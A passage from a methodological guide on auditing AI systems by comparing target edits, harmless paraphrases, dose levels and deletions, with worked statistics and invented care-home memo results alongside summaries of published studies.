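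They also ran each prompt ten times to compare the edits with sampling noise alone. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers changed more with the edit than between repeated runs of the same prompt. In 12 of those 14, no measure showed a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. Repeated runs alone would therefore not have distinguished a reaction to the edit from a reaction to any rewording. The figure of 12 is approximate, because the two comparisons used different statistics and the paraphrase test was structurally more demanding.

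The choice of harmless edit also affects the result. Yang and colleagues tried adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." On the question about managing at home, the emphatic edit flipped the smaller model's answers 26 percentage points more often than this sentence did, but only 17 points more often than the paraphrases did. The emphatic edits often rewrote half the text or more, so adding one sentence was too small a change to compare them with. The paraphrases also sometimes changed less text than intended, which may have made the 17-point difference slightly too large.

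Yang and colleagues' other two re-analyses are weaker evidence. One used Q-Pain, which tests whether a patient's race and gender affect decisions about pain treatment. With GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, they found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, and in 4 of those 5, a matching paraphrase also had a significant effect. This shows that the model was unstable, but the demographic effects could still have been larger than the paraphrase effects, and the analysis did not test this.

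DiscrimEval asks models for yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. On Llama 3.1 70B, changing a person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 demographic changes had a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing on any of five measures. These measures didn't record whether an answer had moved towards yes or no, so they could miss a consistent bias. For example, paraphrases might move answers just as far as a change of race but in both directions, with an average effect near zero, while the change of race moves them mostly one way. A comparison that includes the direction of each change would be a better way to look for such a bias.

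A method that rejects so many published effects might be too strict. Yang and colleagues checked this with a positive control, an edit that should clearly change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. As a negative control, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant extra effect. The fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046), which is unsurprising among five tests.

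The positive control shows only that the method can detect an enormous effect. The medical datasets had 50 to 100 cases each, apart from MedQA, so the test could easily have missed moderate effects. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Such paraphrases would make the harmless edits look more disruptive than they are, and so make a real effect of the target edit harder to detect.

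### Why expert checks are not enough

Expert confirmation that an edit leaves the medical facts unchanged doesn't explain why a model's answer changed. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, GPT-4o lost accuracy when the patients sounded uncertain, but it might have lost as much after a plain rewording.

Comparing the target edit with harmless edits has the opposite weakness. It can show that uncertainty affects a model more than other rewordings do, but not whether the effect is a fault. So the tester needs experts to judge whether the answer should change, and harmless edits to find out whether the target edit caused the change. The experts should also check that the harmless edits really are harmless, because the comparison is invalid if they aren't.

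### A worked test for flips

A tester who has only categorical answers can use McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947). Kostić and colleagues used it to compare right and wrong answers before and after rewording. It can also compare how often answers flip after target edits and after harmless edits.

Suppose the tester has 100 care-home memos and makes a target edit and a harmless edit to each. The invented results for two systems are:

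| When the recommendation flips | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| After both edits | 6 | 10 |
| After the target edit only | 9 | 20 |
| After the harmless edit only | 8 | 4 |
| After neither edit | 77 | 66 |
| Total flips, target against harmless | 15 against 14 | 30 against 14 |
| Exact p-value | 1.0 | 0.0015 |

Memos that flip after both edits, or after neither, don't show which edit has more effect. The test excludes them and compares the number of memos that flip only after one edit with the number that flip only after the other. These counts are 9 and 8 for system A, and 20 and 4 for system B. If the two edits were equally disruptive, each of these memos would be equally likely to fall in either group.

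For system B, the question is how often 24 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4. If n is the number of memos in the two groups and m is the size of the smaller group, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With n = 24 and m = 4, this is 2 × 12,951 / 16,777,216, or about 0.0015. For system A, 9 against 8 is as even as 17 tosses can be, so p is 1.0.

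The test assumes that the memos are independent. If the tester had made 100 memos by changing the names in ten originals, these p-values would make the results look much more certain than they are.

### Repeated runs and free text

Repeated runs show more precisely how the system responds to each memo, but they can't replace testing more memos, because even a hundred runs of one pair are weak evidence about other homes.

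Even a single pair can require many runs. Suppose the system recommends approval in 14 of 20 runs of the base version and in 8 of 20 runs of the edited version. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, gives p = 0.11, even though the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points.

Some outputs, such as the memo's list of concerns, are free text and have no categories to count. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test for these. The tester collects k replies to each version. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tester then measures how similar the base version's replies are to one another, and how similar they are to the edited version's replies. If the edit has no effect, the two sets of similarities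 should look alike. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the two sets differ.

To test whether the difference could be due to chance, a program pools all 2k replies, splits them at random into two groups of k, and calculates the difference again. It repeats this B times. If the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one in c of the B repetitions, then p = (1 + c)/(1 + B). The shuffling needs no new replies.

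In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question and added an instruction to play a role. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, changed the replies significantly, but two of the four other roles, comedian and conference reviewer, did. Several smaller models showed no such pattern.

On its own, this test compares the effect of the edit only with sampling noise, so a significant result could still mean that the system reacts to any rewording. To address this, Rauba and colleagues ran a second experiment, about heart disease, with two kinds of edits. Control edits, such as a different patient name, should not change the advice. Target edits, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in another risk group, should change it. They compared how often the test detected a change after each kind of edit. A good system would show many changes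 after the target edits and few after the control edits.

The result also depends on the embedding model. Two replies that differ only in whether they approve the plan may have very similar embeddings, because they share most of their words. So Rauba and colleagues treat a non-significant result as a failure to detect a change in meaning with the chosen measure, not as proof that the replies come from the same distribution.

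### Many comparisons

If a tester runs all four tests on the care-home memos and checks the recommendation, the score and the concerns each time, that makes 12 comparisons. If no edit has any extra effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. With 120 significance tests, as in the re-analysis of MedPerturb, about six would be significant by chance.

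The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues applied it to groups of 12 tests, which gave a threshold of 0.05/12, or about 0.004. System B's p-value of 0.0015 would fall below it.

The stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect. Correcting for 12 comparisons requires about 75% more replies to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, according to the formula that Rauba and colleagues give. The tester can avoid some of this increase by choosing one main comparison for each test before seeing any output. A tester who chose it afterwards could pick the one with the smallest p-value. In a dose test with several levels, the tester can use a single trend test instead of many pairwise ones.

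### Reporting a result of no effect

System A's p-value of 1.0 does not prove that the target edit has no extra effect. In 100 memos, the target edit flipped one more recommendation than the harmless edit, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with as many as nine extra flips per hundred memos. For system B, the difference is 16 points, with an interval from about 7 to 25.

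A report of no effect should therefore include the smallest effect the test could have detected. Helzner (2026) gives an example in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, although his experiment changed the temperature setting rather than a document. He measured how reliably models chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. His measure, α, is zero for random choices and rises as choices follow expected utility more closely. He tested whether α falls as the temperature rises.

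When GPT-4o chose which insurance claims to investigate, α fell by about 25 for each one-unit increase in temperature, and the 90% interval excluded zero. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimated fall was 2.9, and the interval ran from a fall of 43 to a rise of 31. That interval includes a fall as large as GPT-4o's, so these results don't show that temperature affects one model and not the other.

Helzner then calculated what size of effect the Claude experiment could have detected. The slope had a standard deviation of about 22.1, and his criterion was a 95% probability that the true slope was negative. To meet it, an estimate would have to be at least 1.645 standard deviations below zero, a fall of about 36. This is 12 times the fall he observed for Claude and larger than the fall for GPT-4o. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's, so he describes the result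 as no effect at the achievable resolution, "not a measured zero".

Even if the true fall were exactly 36, about half of all repeats of the experiment would miss it, because their estimates would come out below 36. For an 80% chance of detection with the same uncertainty, the true fall would have to be about 55.

Testers can do the same calculation for the memos, ideally before the test. Suppose 8% of memos flip only after the harmless edit, as with system A. With 100 memos, the target edit would need to cause about 16 percentage points more flips than the harmless edit for an 80% chance of a significant result. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same reliability would take about 660 memos, so 100 are too few if a difference that small would matter to the care homes.

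## Dose tests: does a larger risk move the output?

A test with two versions of the memo can only show that the risk score rises when the sensors miss 20% of falls instead of 5%. A dose test uses more levels, such as 50%, so it can also show whether the score keeps rising or whether the system gives the same high score to any miss rate that sounds bad.

People often do badly on such tests. In one survey, three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They answered $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount by only 10%. Such a weak response to the size of a problem is called scope insensitivity. *Does Chat GPT display scope insensitivity*, an early and informal forum post, found it in ChatGPT too. The author asked what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that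 affected its employees. The answers hardly depended on the size of the problem, even when the model had to reason first. More recent findings are more mixed.

### Setting the levels

The tester first chooses one input that should affect the risk, such as the probability of harm, its severity, the number of people exposed, or how easily the home could reverse the decision. The miss rate in the memo is a probability. The tester could vary severity by changing how long a resident lies on the floor before someone comes, and reversibility by changing whether the home can rehire its night staff if the sensors work poorly. Reversibility has no natural unit, so someone who knows care homes would have to rank its levels before the test.

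Four levels of the miss rate are a sensible minimum. If a system's scores are unrelated to the miss rate, three different scores will still be in rising order by chance in about 1 of 6 tests, four in about 1 of 24, and five in about 1 of 120.

The levels should include an extreme that any competent reader would notice, such as sensors that miss half of all falls. If the score still doesn't change, the reason isn't that the levels were too close together.

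A dose test should also include zero, but the results at zero can differ from those at a very small risk. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided whether a user should accept money for an inconvenience, such as a longer walk or some pain. Their answers often changed abruptly when the inconvenience fell to zero, and most of the models tended to reject or undervalue money offered for no inconvenience. A careful reader might also doubt a claim of zero risk, such as a memo saying that the sensors never miss a fall. The tester should therefore report the results at zero separately and fit the trend to the levels above it.

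The tester writes down the expected curve, then runs each level several times, each time in a fresh conversation. The same design works for varying the size of a planted error or the strength of pressure on the system.

### Why each level needs its own conversation

If the tester pastes all the versions of the memo into one conversation, the system can detect that only the miss rate differs, then rank the versions and space out its scores. The curve will look sensible even if the system would give every version the same score when each is sent alone, as a care home would send it in practice.

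In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate, on a scale from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12. They fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, twice the money gives twice the rating. If ρ is close to 0, the curve is almost a step, and winning £0.20 is rated nearly as high as winning £12.

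For the two models tested in every setting, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20 when each amount had its own prompt. It rose to 0.34 to 0.56 when the model could see its earlier ratings, and to 0.87 to 0.98 when all the amounts were in one prompt. Ten times the money therefore multiplied the rating by about 1.5 with separate prompts and by 7 to 10 with a single prompt.

Although their ratings were flat, the models could use the amounts when choosing between a gamble and a sure sum. GPT-5-nano, Kimi K2.5 and three other models took the gamble in at least 94% of the trials where it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10% of those where it had the lower. But a choice always gives the model two amounts to compare.

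Rating scales make this problem worse. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* points out that answers on such scales have only a relative meaning, just as a dog can be big for a pet but small for a mammal. In separate runs, the system has to supply its own standard of comparison. The tester can help by stating in the question what scores of 0, 50 and 100 mean, or by asking for a quantity with a unit, such as the chance that a resident suffers a serious injury within a year.

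Some recent models make the same choices whether they see all the options together or each one separately, at least when they can calculate the answer. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing and a sure payment, which took eleven values from 5 to 15 tokens. They estimated the sure payment at which each model was indifferent between the two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, this point was the same in both settings. For Claude Opus 5, it differed by about 1.5 tokens.

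A joint run is still useful as a follow-up. If the system gives each version about the same score separately but ranks them correctly when given them together, it can distinguish the versions but doesn't use the difference when scoring a single memo.

### What the curves can mean

Testers usually hope to see the output rise with the risk, but it may rise less than it should. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) show this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using the patient descriptions from Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of ChatGPT Health. They told models how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly, and varied this ratio, r, from 0.1 to 100.

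If p is the probability of an emergency, sending the patient to hospital has the lower expected cost when pr > 1 − p, or

p > 1/(1 + r).

A model that follows the instruction should therefore send patients to hospital when p is above 91% if r is 0.1, above 9% if r is 10, and above 1% if r is 100. The researchers asked each model for the probability and the recommendation in separate queries, then worked out from 1,248 cases which ratio best explained its decisions.

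When they reasoned before answering, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. Without reasoning, the answers from GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed. Answers from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction but by less than the instruction required, especially at the extremes, so a test limited to the middle of the range would have missed much of the shortfall. However, this experiment stated the severity in the instructions, and a system that follows such instructions may still overlook a severe risk mentioned in passing in a memo.

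A model's output can change with the number of people harmed when a case is presented as text, yet barely change when the same case is presented as an image. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others. They used seven ratios, from one person saved for every ten lost to ten saved for every one lost. Across these ratios, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 with text but stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 with images. The models could read the words in the images almost perfectly, so poor reading does not explain the difference. All six models are older than the current generation, but if the care home sends scanned memos, the result is a reason to repeat the dose test on scans.

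A step, or sudden change in output, is normal when the output is a choice. A model that maximises its average payoff in Mikaelson and colleagues' game takes the gamble when the sure payment is below 10 tokens and the sure payment when it is above 10. A step in a risk score needs a reason, such as a safety standard that sets a maximum miss rate, because it means the system is treating two nearly identical plans very differently.

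A saturated curve rises at first and then levels off. Levelling off is unavoidable near the top of the scale, because a plan that scores 98 has almost no room to rise. If the score levels off at 60, it may depend on whether a risk is present but not on how large the risk is.

A tester who compares only two levels of risk can't distinguish saturation from a strong but proportionate response. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a case about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. When the researchers added a severe consequence, people's preferences shifted moderately, but some models reversed theirs completely. Testing a series of consequences from mild to severe would show whether those models reverse at the first mention of harm.

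*ManagerBench* (2025) also compares two levels of severity. The models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people had rated as more harmful, though many still avoided it too rarely. Because these were different scenarios rather than versions of the same one, something other than severity may have caused the difference.

A reversed curve falls as the risk grows. *Scope insensitivity in juries*, another forum post, quotes research in which people judged a crime less severe when it had more victims. In ten years of real verdicts, juries also awarded higher punitive damages when fewer people were harmed. If an AI system's curve reverses, the tester should check the materials before blaming the system. For example, the system may have taken a 50% miss rate for a typing error and used a lower figure.

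### When a flat curve is correct

Sometimes the dose should have little or no effect on the output. If the law requires a member of staff on every floor at night, a reliable system should reject the plan at any miss rate. If the staff also check every room each hour, the sensors may matter so little that the score should hardly change. If the question is only whether the manager's arithmetic is right, the answer should be the same at every dose, as long as the figures are consistent with each other.

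The tester can check whether the legal requirement explains the flat curve by deleting that requirement from the memo and repeating the test. If the score then rises with the miss rate, the system was probably applying the law. If the score stays flat, the system was probably ignoring the miss rate.

In moral dilemmas, a flat curve can reflect a principle. Someone who believes it is always wrong to sacrifice one person for others will refuse regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B seemed to follow such a rule in Yang, Xu and colleagues' text dilemmas, where it acted in only about 10% of cases. But when the same dilemmas were presented as images, it acted in nearly all of them, regardless of the numbers. Both curves are flat, but the model gave mostly opposite answers to the same dilemmas, so it was not applying a consistent principle.

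### The care-home memo at four miss rates

Suppose the tester runs the memo ten times at each of four miss rates, and always changes the number of undetected falls to match. The tester writes this number as falls per year at every level, even though 0.6 falls a year sounds odd, because a change of unit would be a second edit. The invented results are:

| Miss rate | Undetected falls a year | Average risk score | Recommendation in all ten runs |
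|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 34 | Approve with conditions |
| 5% | 3 | 40 | Approve with conditions |
| 20% | 12 | 55 | Approve with conditions |
| 50% | 30 | 71 | Approve with conditions |

Suppose also that harmless edits move the average score by at most 3 points. The 37-point rise is then far too large to be general instability. But the recommendation never changes, so a tester who recorded only the flip rate would conclude that the miss rate has no effect.

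One possible explanation is that the middle option is the best choice over a wide range of risks. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use a model of medical decisions with three options: diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. The same reasoning applies to the memo. Suppose that approving a dangerous plan costs 5 units, rejecting a safe plan costs 1, and attaching conditions costs 0.2 in either case. If p is the probability that the plan is dangerous, the expected costs are

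approve: 5p; reject: 1 − p; approve with conditions: 0.2.

Conditions have the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 4% and 80%, so the system's estimate of the danger could rise from 5% to 75% without changing the recommendation.

To check this explanation, the tester can ask for the probability of serious harm and the recommendation in separate, fresh conversations. If the probability rises steeply with the miss rate, the steady recommendation may reflect the weight the system gives each kind of mistake, and the care home can decide whether it agrees with that weighting. The tester can also add a level at which the sensors miss 90% of falls. If the system still doesn't reject the plan, its recommendation may not depend on the miss rate at all.

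An expert might say that any home should reject sensors that miss half of all falls. If the tester wrote this into the expected response before the test, a system that accepts such sensors fails at that level, even if its score changes with the risk as it should.

A system may mention the miss rate at every level without giving it any weight, so the list of concerns can't substitute for the score. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements of patients' preferences to two medical cases and asked four models to rate how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. The models acknowledged the preferences every time, but their ratings shifted by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. This was a small pilot with one run per version, and nobody had established how large the shifts should have been.

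### Measuring the trend

The slope is the average change in the output per unit of dose. If x is the miss rate, y is the risk score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, the least-squares slope is

β = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 1,084/1,482 ≈ 0.73.

Each extra percentage point on the miss rate therefore adds about 0.73 points to the score on average. The score rises faster at low miss rates, by 1.5 points per percentage point between 1% and 5%, compared with about 0.5 between 20% and 50%.

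Kendall's tau measures order and ignores distance. The tester compares every pair of levels, counts the pairs in which the higher dose has the higher score (C) and those in which it has the lower score (D), and divides the difference by the number of pairs:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2],

where n is the number of levels. The four scores above give six pairs, all in the right order, so τ is 1. If the score at 20% were 38 instead of 55, one pair would be in the wrong order and τ would be (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 doesn't show that the response is large enough, since scores of 34, 35, 36 and 37 would also give it.

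A one-sided trend test checks whether the slope is greater than zero by more than chance would explain. The tester divides the slope by its standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution. For the four average scores, this gives p = 0.009, but that result applies to only one memo. To generalize to other memos, the tester can calculate a slope for each of many memos and test whether the average slope is above zero.

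An average slope can be positive even if the score falls between some levels in many memos. The tester should therefore also report the share of cases that are monotone, meaning the score rises at every level. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) shows why, using 45 small language models trained on adults' speech to children. In one experiment, the text mentioned two objects, such as a ball and a cup, and then named one up to three more times. The dose was the number of repetitions, and the response was how much more strongly the model predicted the repeated name than the other one.

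| Models | Slope per repetition | Kendall's tau | Monotone cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, least training | 0.58 | 0.39 | 25 of 25 |
| Largest, most training | 1.07 | 0.32 | 12 of 25 |

Both trends are highly significant, and the slope for the largest models is nearly twice that for the smallest. But in more than half of the largest models' cases, at least one extra repetition did not strengthen the prediction. The 25 cases cover only five pairs of nouns, each tested on five separately trained models, so they are weak evidence about other words.

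Tau is only 0.39 in the first row even though every case is monotone. Tau within a single monotone case would be 1, so the lower figure must come from comparing readings across cases with different starting points. Calculating tau for each case and then averaging the results would show how consistently the system responds.

A trend test can also show whether a model uses the evidence it is given. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose this for models that judge or label data. They add increasing amounts of noise to the input, with five repetitions at each level, and fit a line to the model's accuracy. They accept the model for a task only if the slope is significantly negative. If accuracy doesn't fall as the evidence gets worse, the model may be relying on something else, such as memorised answers.

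GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell on all four text datasets as the researchers dropped words and added typing errors. When they added random noise to the values in tables of numbers, performance fell significantly in only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks that required predicting a number. Up to about 14 of the 138 classification tasks could have been counted as sensitive by chance, because the researchers ran two tests on most of them, with different kinds of noise, and required only one to be significant at the 0.05 threshold.

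A result here can be flat even if the model does not rely on shortcuts. A model that is only guessing on the clean data would do no worse with noise added, and some of the noisy columns may not have mattered to the answer. Median accuracy on clean data was 62% for tasks with a flat response and 69% for the others, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no difference.

With a one-sided test, the procedure also labels a task "insensitive" when accuracy rises with noise, just as it does when accuracy stays flat. This happened on a dataset of liver patients, where the p-value was 1.0000 for both kinds of noise. Khomiakov and Frellsen acknowledge that a significant linear trend does not guarantee a fall at every step. Testers who use a one-sided test should therefore check the sign of each slope and plot the curve.

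### A language model as the tester

A language model can also run dose tests on another system. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine statistical models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. It could only submit invented patients and see the predictions, not the models' inner workings. For example, it could raise a patient's age in steps while keeping everything else the same.

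Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model on data from a large stroke trial to predict two outcomes: death, and death or dependency. They then made three faulty copies of each of these eight clean models. One copy reversed the effect of a known risk factor, one contained a sudden step in risk with no medical basis, and one predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. The prompt did not mention planted faults, and a program judged the reports by rules the researchers had fixed before the first run.

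The faulty model reverses the effect of age. Let f(x) be the clean model's prediction for a patient, on the log-odds scale, and f(x₀) its prediction for the same patient at the median age. The faulty model returns 2f(x₀) − f(x). If the clean model's prediction for an old patient is one unit above f(x₀), the faulty model's prediction is one unit below it, so the dose curve for age runs in the opposite direction.

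GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits, including all three audits of the model with the reversed age effect. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models. GPT-6 Astra found the fault in 23 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest reversal, which concerned a disorder of spatial perception. This factor had an average effect of 0.29 in the clean model, while the other reversed factors had effects of 0.44 to 1.75.

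It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass the check, but about 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. Audits listed an average of 17 problems for clean models and 10 for faulty ones. The order of the list was more useful than its length, because the planted fault came first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it.

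Liu and Yang wrote a script to detect these three kinds of fault, and it found all 24 faults. They gave the script a list of known risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of fault, so the study does not show how well a language model finds a kind that nobody has described to it. The prediction models were also easier to test than a system that reads memos. They take each input as a separate number, so GPT-6 Astra could change a patient's age without rewriting a sentence, and they always return the same prediction for the same inputs.

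## Deletion tests: does the system notice what is missing?

Unlike a dose test, a deletion test gives the system no new figure or sentence to react to. Removing the paragraph on power failure from the care-home memo only shortens it, and everything left in it is still true.

Researchers use deletions to study four different tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Task | What the system receives | What a sound system does |
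|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The full memo and the shortened memo | Names the missing paragraph |
| Expected content | Only the shortened memo | Points out that the memo has no plan for a power cut |
| Answerability | A memo that lacks a figure, and a question that depends on it | Says that it can't answer, or asks for the figure |
| Stated reasons | The memo without the passage that the system gave as its reason | Changes its answer, if that passage was the reason |

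### Comparing two versions

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences, and code changes from GitHub. A short conventional program could solve the task perfectly.

The researchers scored the lists with F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed lines that really are missing) and recall R (the share of missing lines that the model lists):

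F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight, six of them correct, then its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is about 0.67. A model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall but very low precision.

These are some of the 2025 results, in percent. "Reasoning" means that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
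|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |

To check whether any change to a long document would be this hard to find, the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99% at finding the insertions in poems, compared with 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8% respectively at finding the deletions.

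Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. This matters because a deletion test on a memo usually removes only one item.

All these models are old. AbsenceBench's project page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists models from the 2025 paper in its top four places, so the page doesn't show how well current systems do. AbsenceBench's task is also easier than the one a care home would set, because the home has no complete memo to compare with.

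### Noticing what a document should contain

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested systems that saw only the edited document. Litvak planted 10 faults in each of 10 open-access psychology papers, based on a list of 62 kinds of fault. The models found nearly everything in his first set, so he made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, he removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required. In another, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

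He then asked AI systems, including the commercial reviewing tools Refine.ink and Reviewer3, to review the papers. A language model checked whether each system's comments matched the planted faults. The runs took place between March and June 2026.

| System | Faults caught, of 100 | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
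| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The systems often caught different faults. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional faults, so the gain came from combining different systems.

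All seven faults that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but no system raised this possibility.

The strength of this evidence is unclear because Litvak does not report how many of the 100 faults were deletions. If 50 were, seven faults picked at random would all be deletions about 0.6% of the time. If 80 were, the chance would be about 20%. Without that number, we also cannot calculate separate detection rates for deletions and alterations.

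Litvak did not measure false positives either, so we don't know how many of the best system's roughly 51 comments per paper were right. The systems that caught the most faults also tended to comment the most, which may explain part of their lead. He spot-checked the faults and the matching but did not verify all 100 by hand. He also built the benchmark with help from Claude, one of the models tested.

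### Scoring an omission

Every memo leaves out thousands of things, most of which don't matter, such as the colour of the sensors. People who know the subject have to decide before the test what a competent reviewer would expect to find. The tester can give the shortened memo to ten care-home managers who have never seen the full one and ask what else it should cover. If eight mention power cuts, the deletion is a fair test. If only one does, a system that fails to mention them is doing about as well as most of the managers. Litvak had no such comparison, so we don't know whether careful psychologists would have caught the seven omissions.

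The tester also has to make sure the fact is gone from the whole document. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) deleted facts from clinical notes to test judges, which are language models that check another system's work. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In the others, the fact usually remained somewhere in the note, or the note no longer read naturally. If the care-home memo's budget includes torches "for room checks during power cuts", removing the main paragraph leaves part of the plan in place.

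The experts should use written criteria to grade how serious each omission is. Fox and colleagues had pairs of models grade the same facts and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them, though the two figures come from different pairs of models and different sets of facts.

A system that lists power failure as a concern for every proposal will pass the deletion test without reading the memo. The tester can detect this by also giving the system the full memo and comparing the outputs.

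Results from Fox and colleagues show how much this comparison matters. Each judge they tested read the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it, and had to flag problems in the note. One judge, told to check that the note was accurate and complete, flagged 40.3% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 31.8% of the complete notes. Another checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, so its flags were almost useless as they stood.

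The grader should read each list of concerns without knowing which version of the care-home memo it came from, and mark only whether it includes the claim that the memo has no plan for a power cut. That claim is true only of the shortened memo. Criticism that the plan is weak, perhaps because too few staff remain to check every room, is a different point and may be fair.

Suppose d is the share of runs on the shortened memo that make this claim, and b is the share on the full memo. The difference, d − b, measures how much the claim depends on the deletion. The invented results for three systems, with 20 runs of each version, are:

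| System | Full memo | Shortened memo | d − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 points |
| B | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 70 points |
| C | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 15 points |

System A has a perfect detection rate, but its claim doesn't depend on the memo's contents. System B notices the deletion most of the time. System C may occasionally notice it, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.23, so 20 runs are too few to tell.

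In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to review answer keys, which list the acceptable answers to a question, after adding a wrong answer or deleting a right one. After the same subtraction of false alarms on unaltered keys, the detection rate was 30% for additions and 9% for deletions, and the interval for deletions included zero.

The tester should record the risk score separately. A system might raise its score from 40 to 50 after the deletion without saying why. It would have reacted to the missing paragraph, but the care home would not learn what to fix. To check that the system isn't just reacting to a shorter memo, the tester can instead delete an irrelevant paragraph of the same length, such as one on the history of the building.

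### Why absence may be hard

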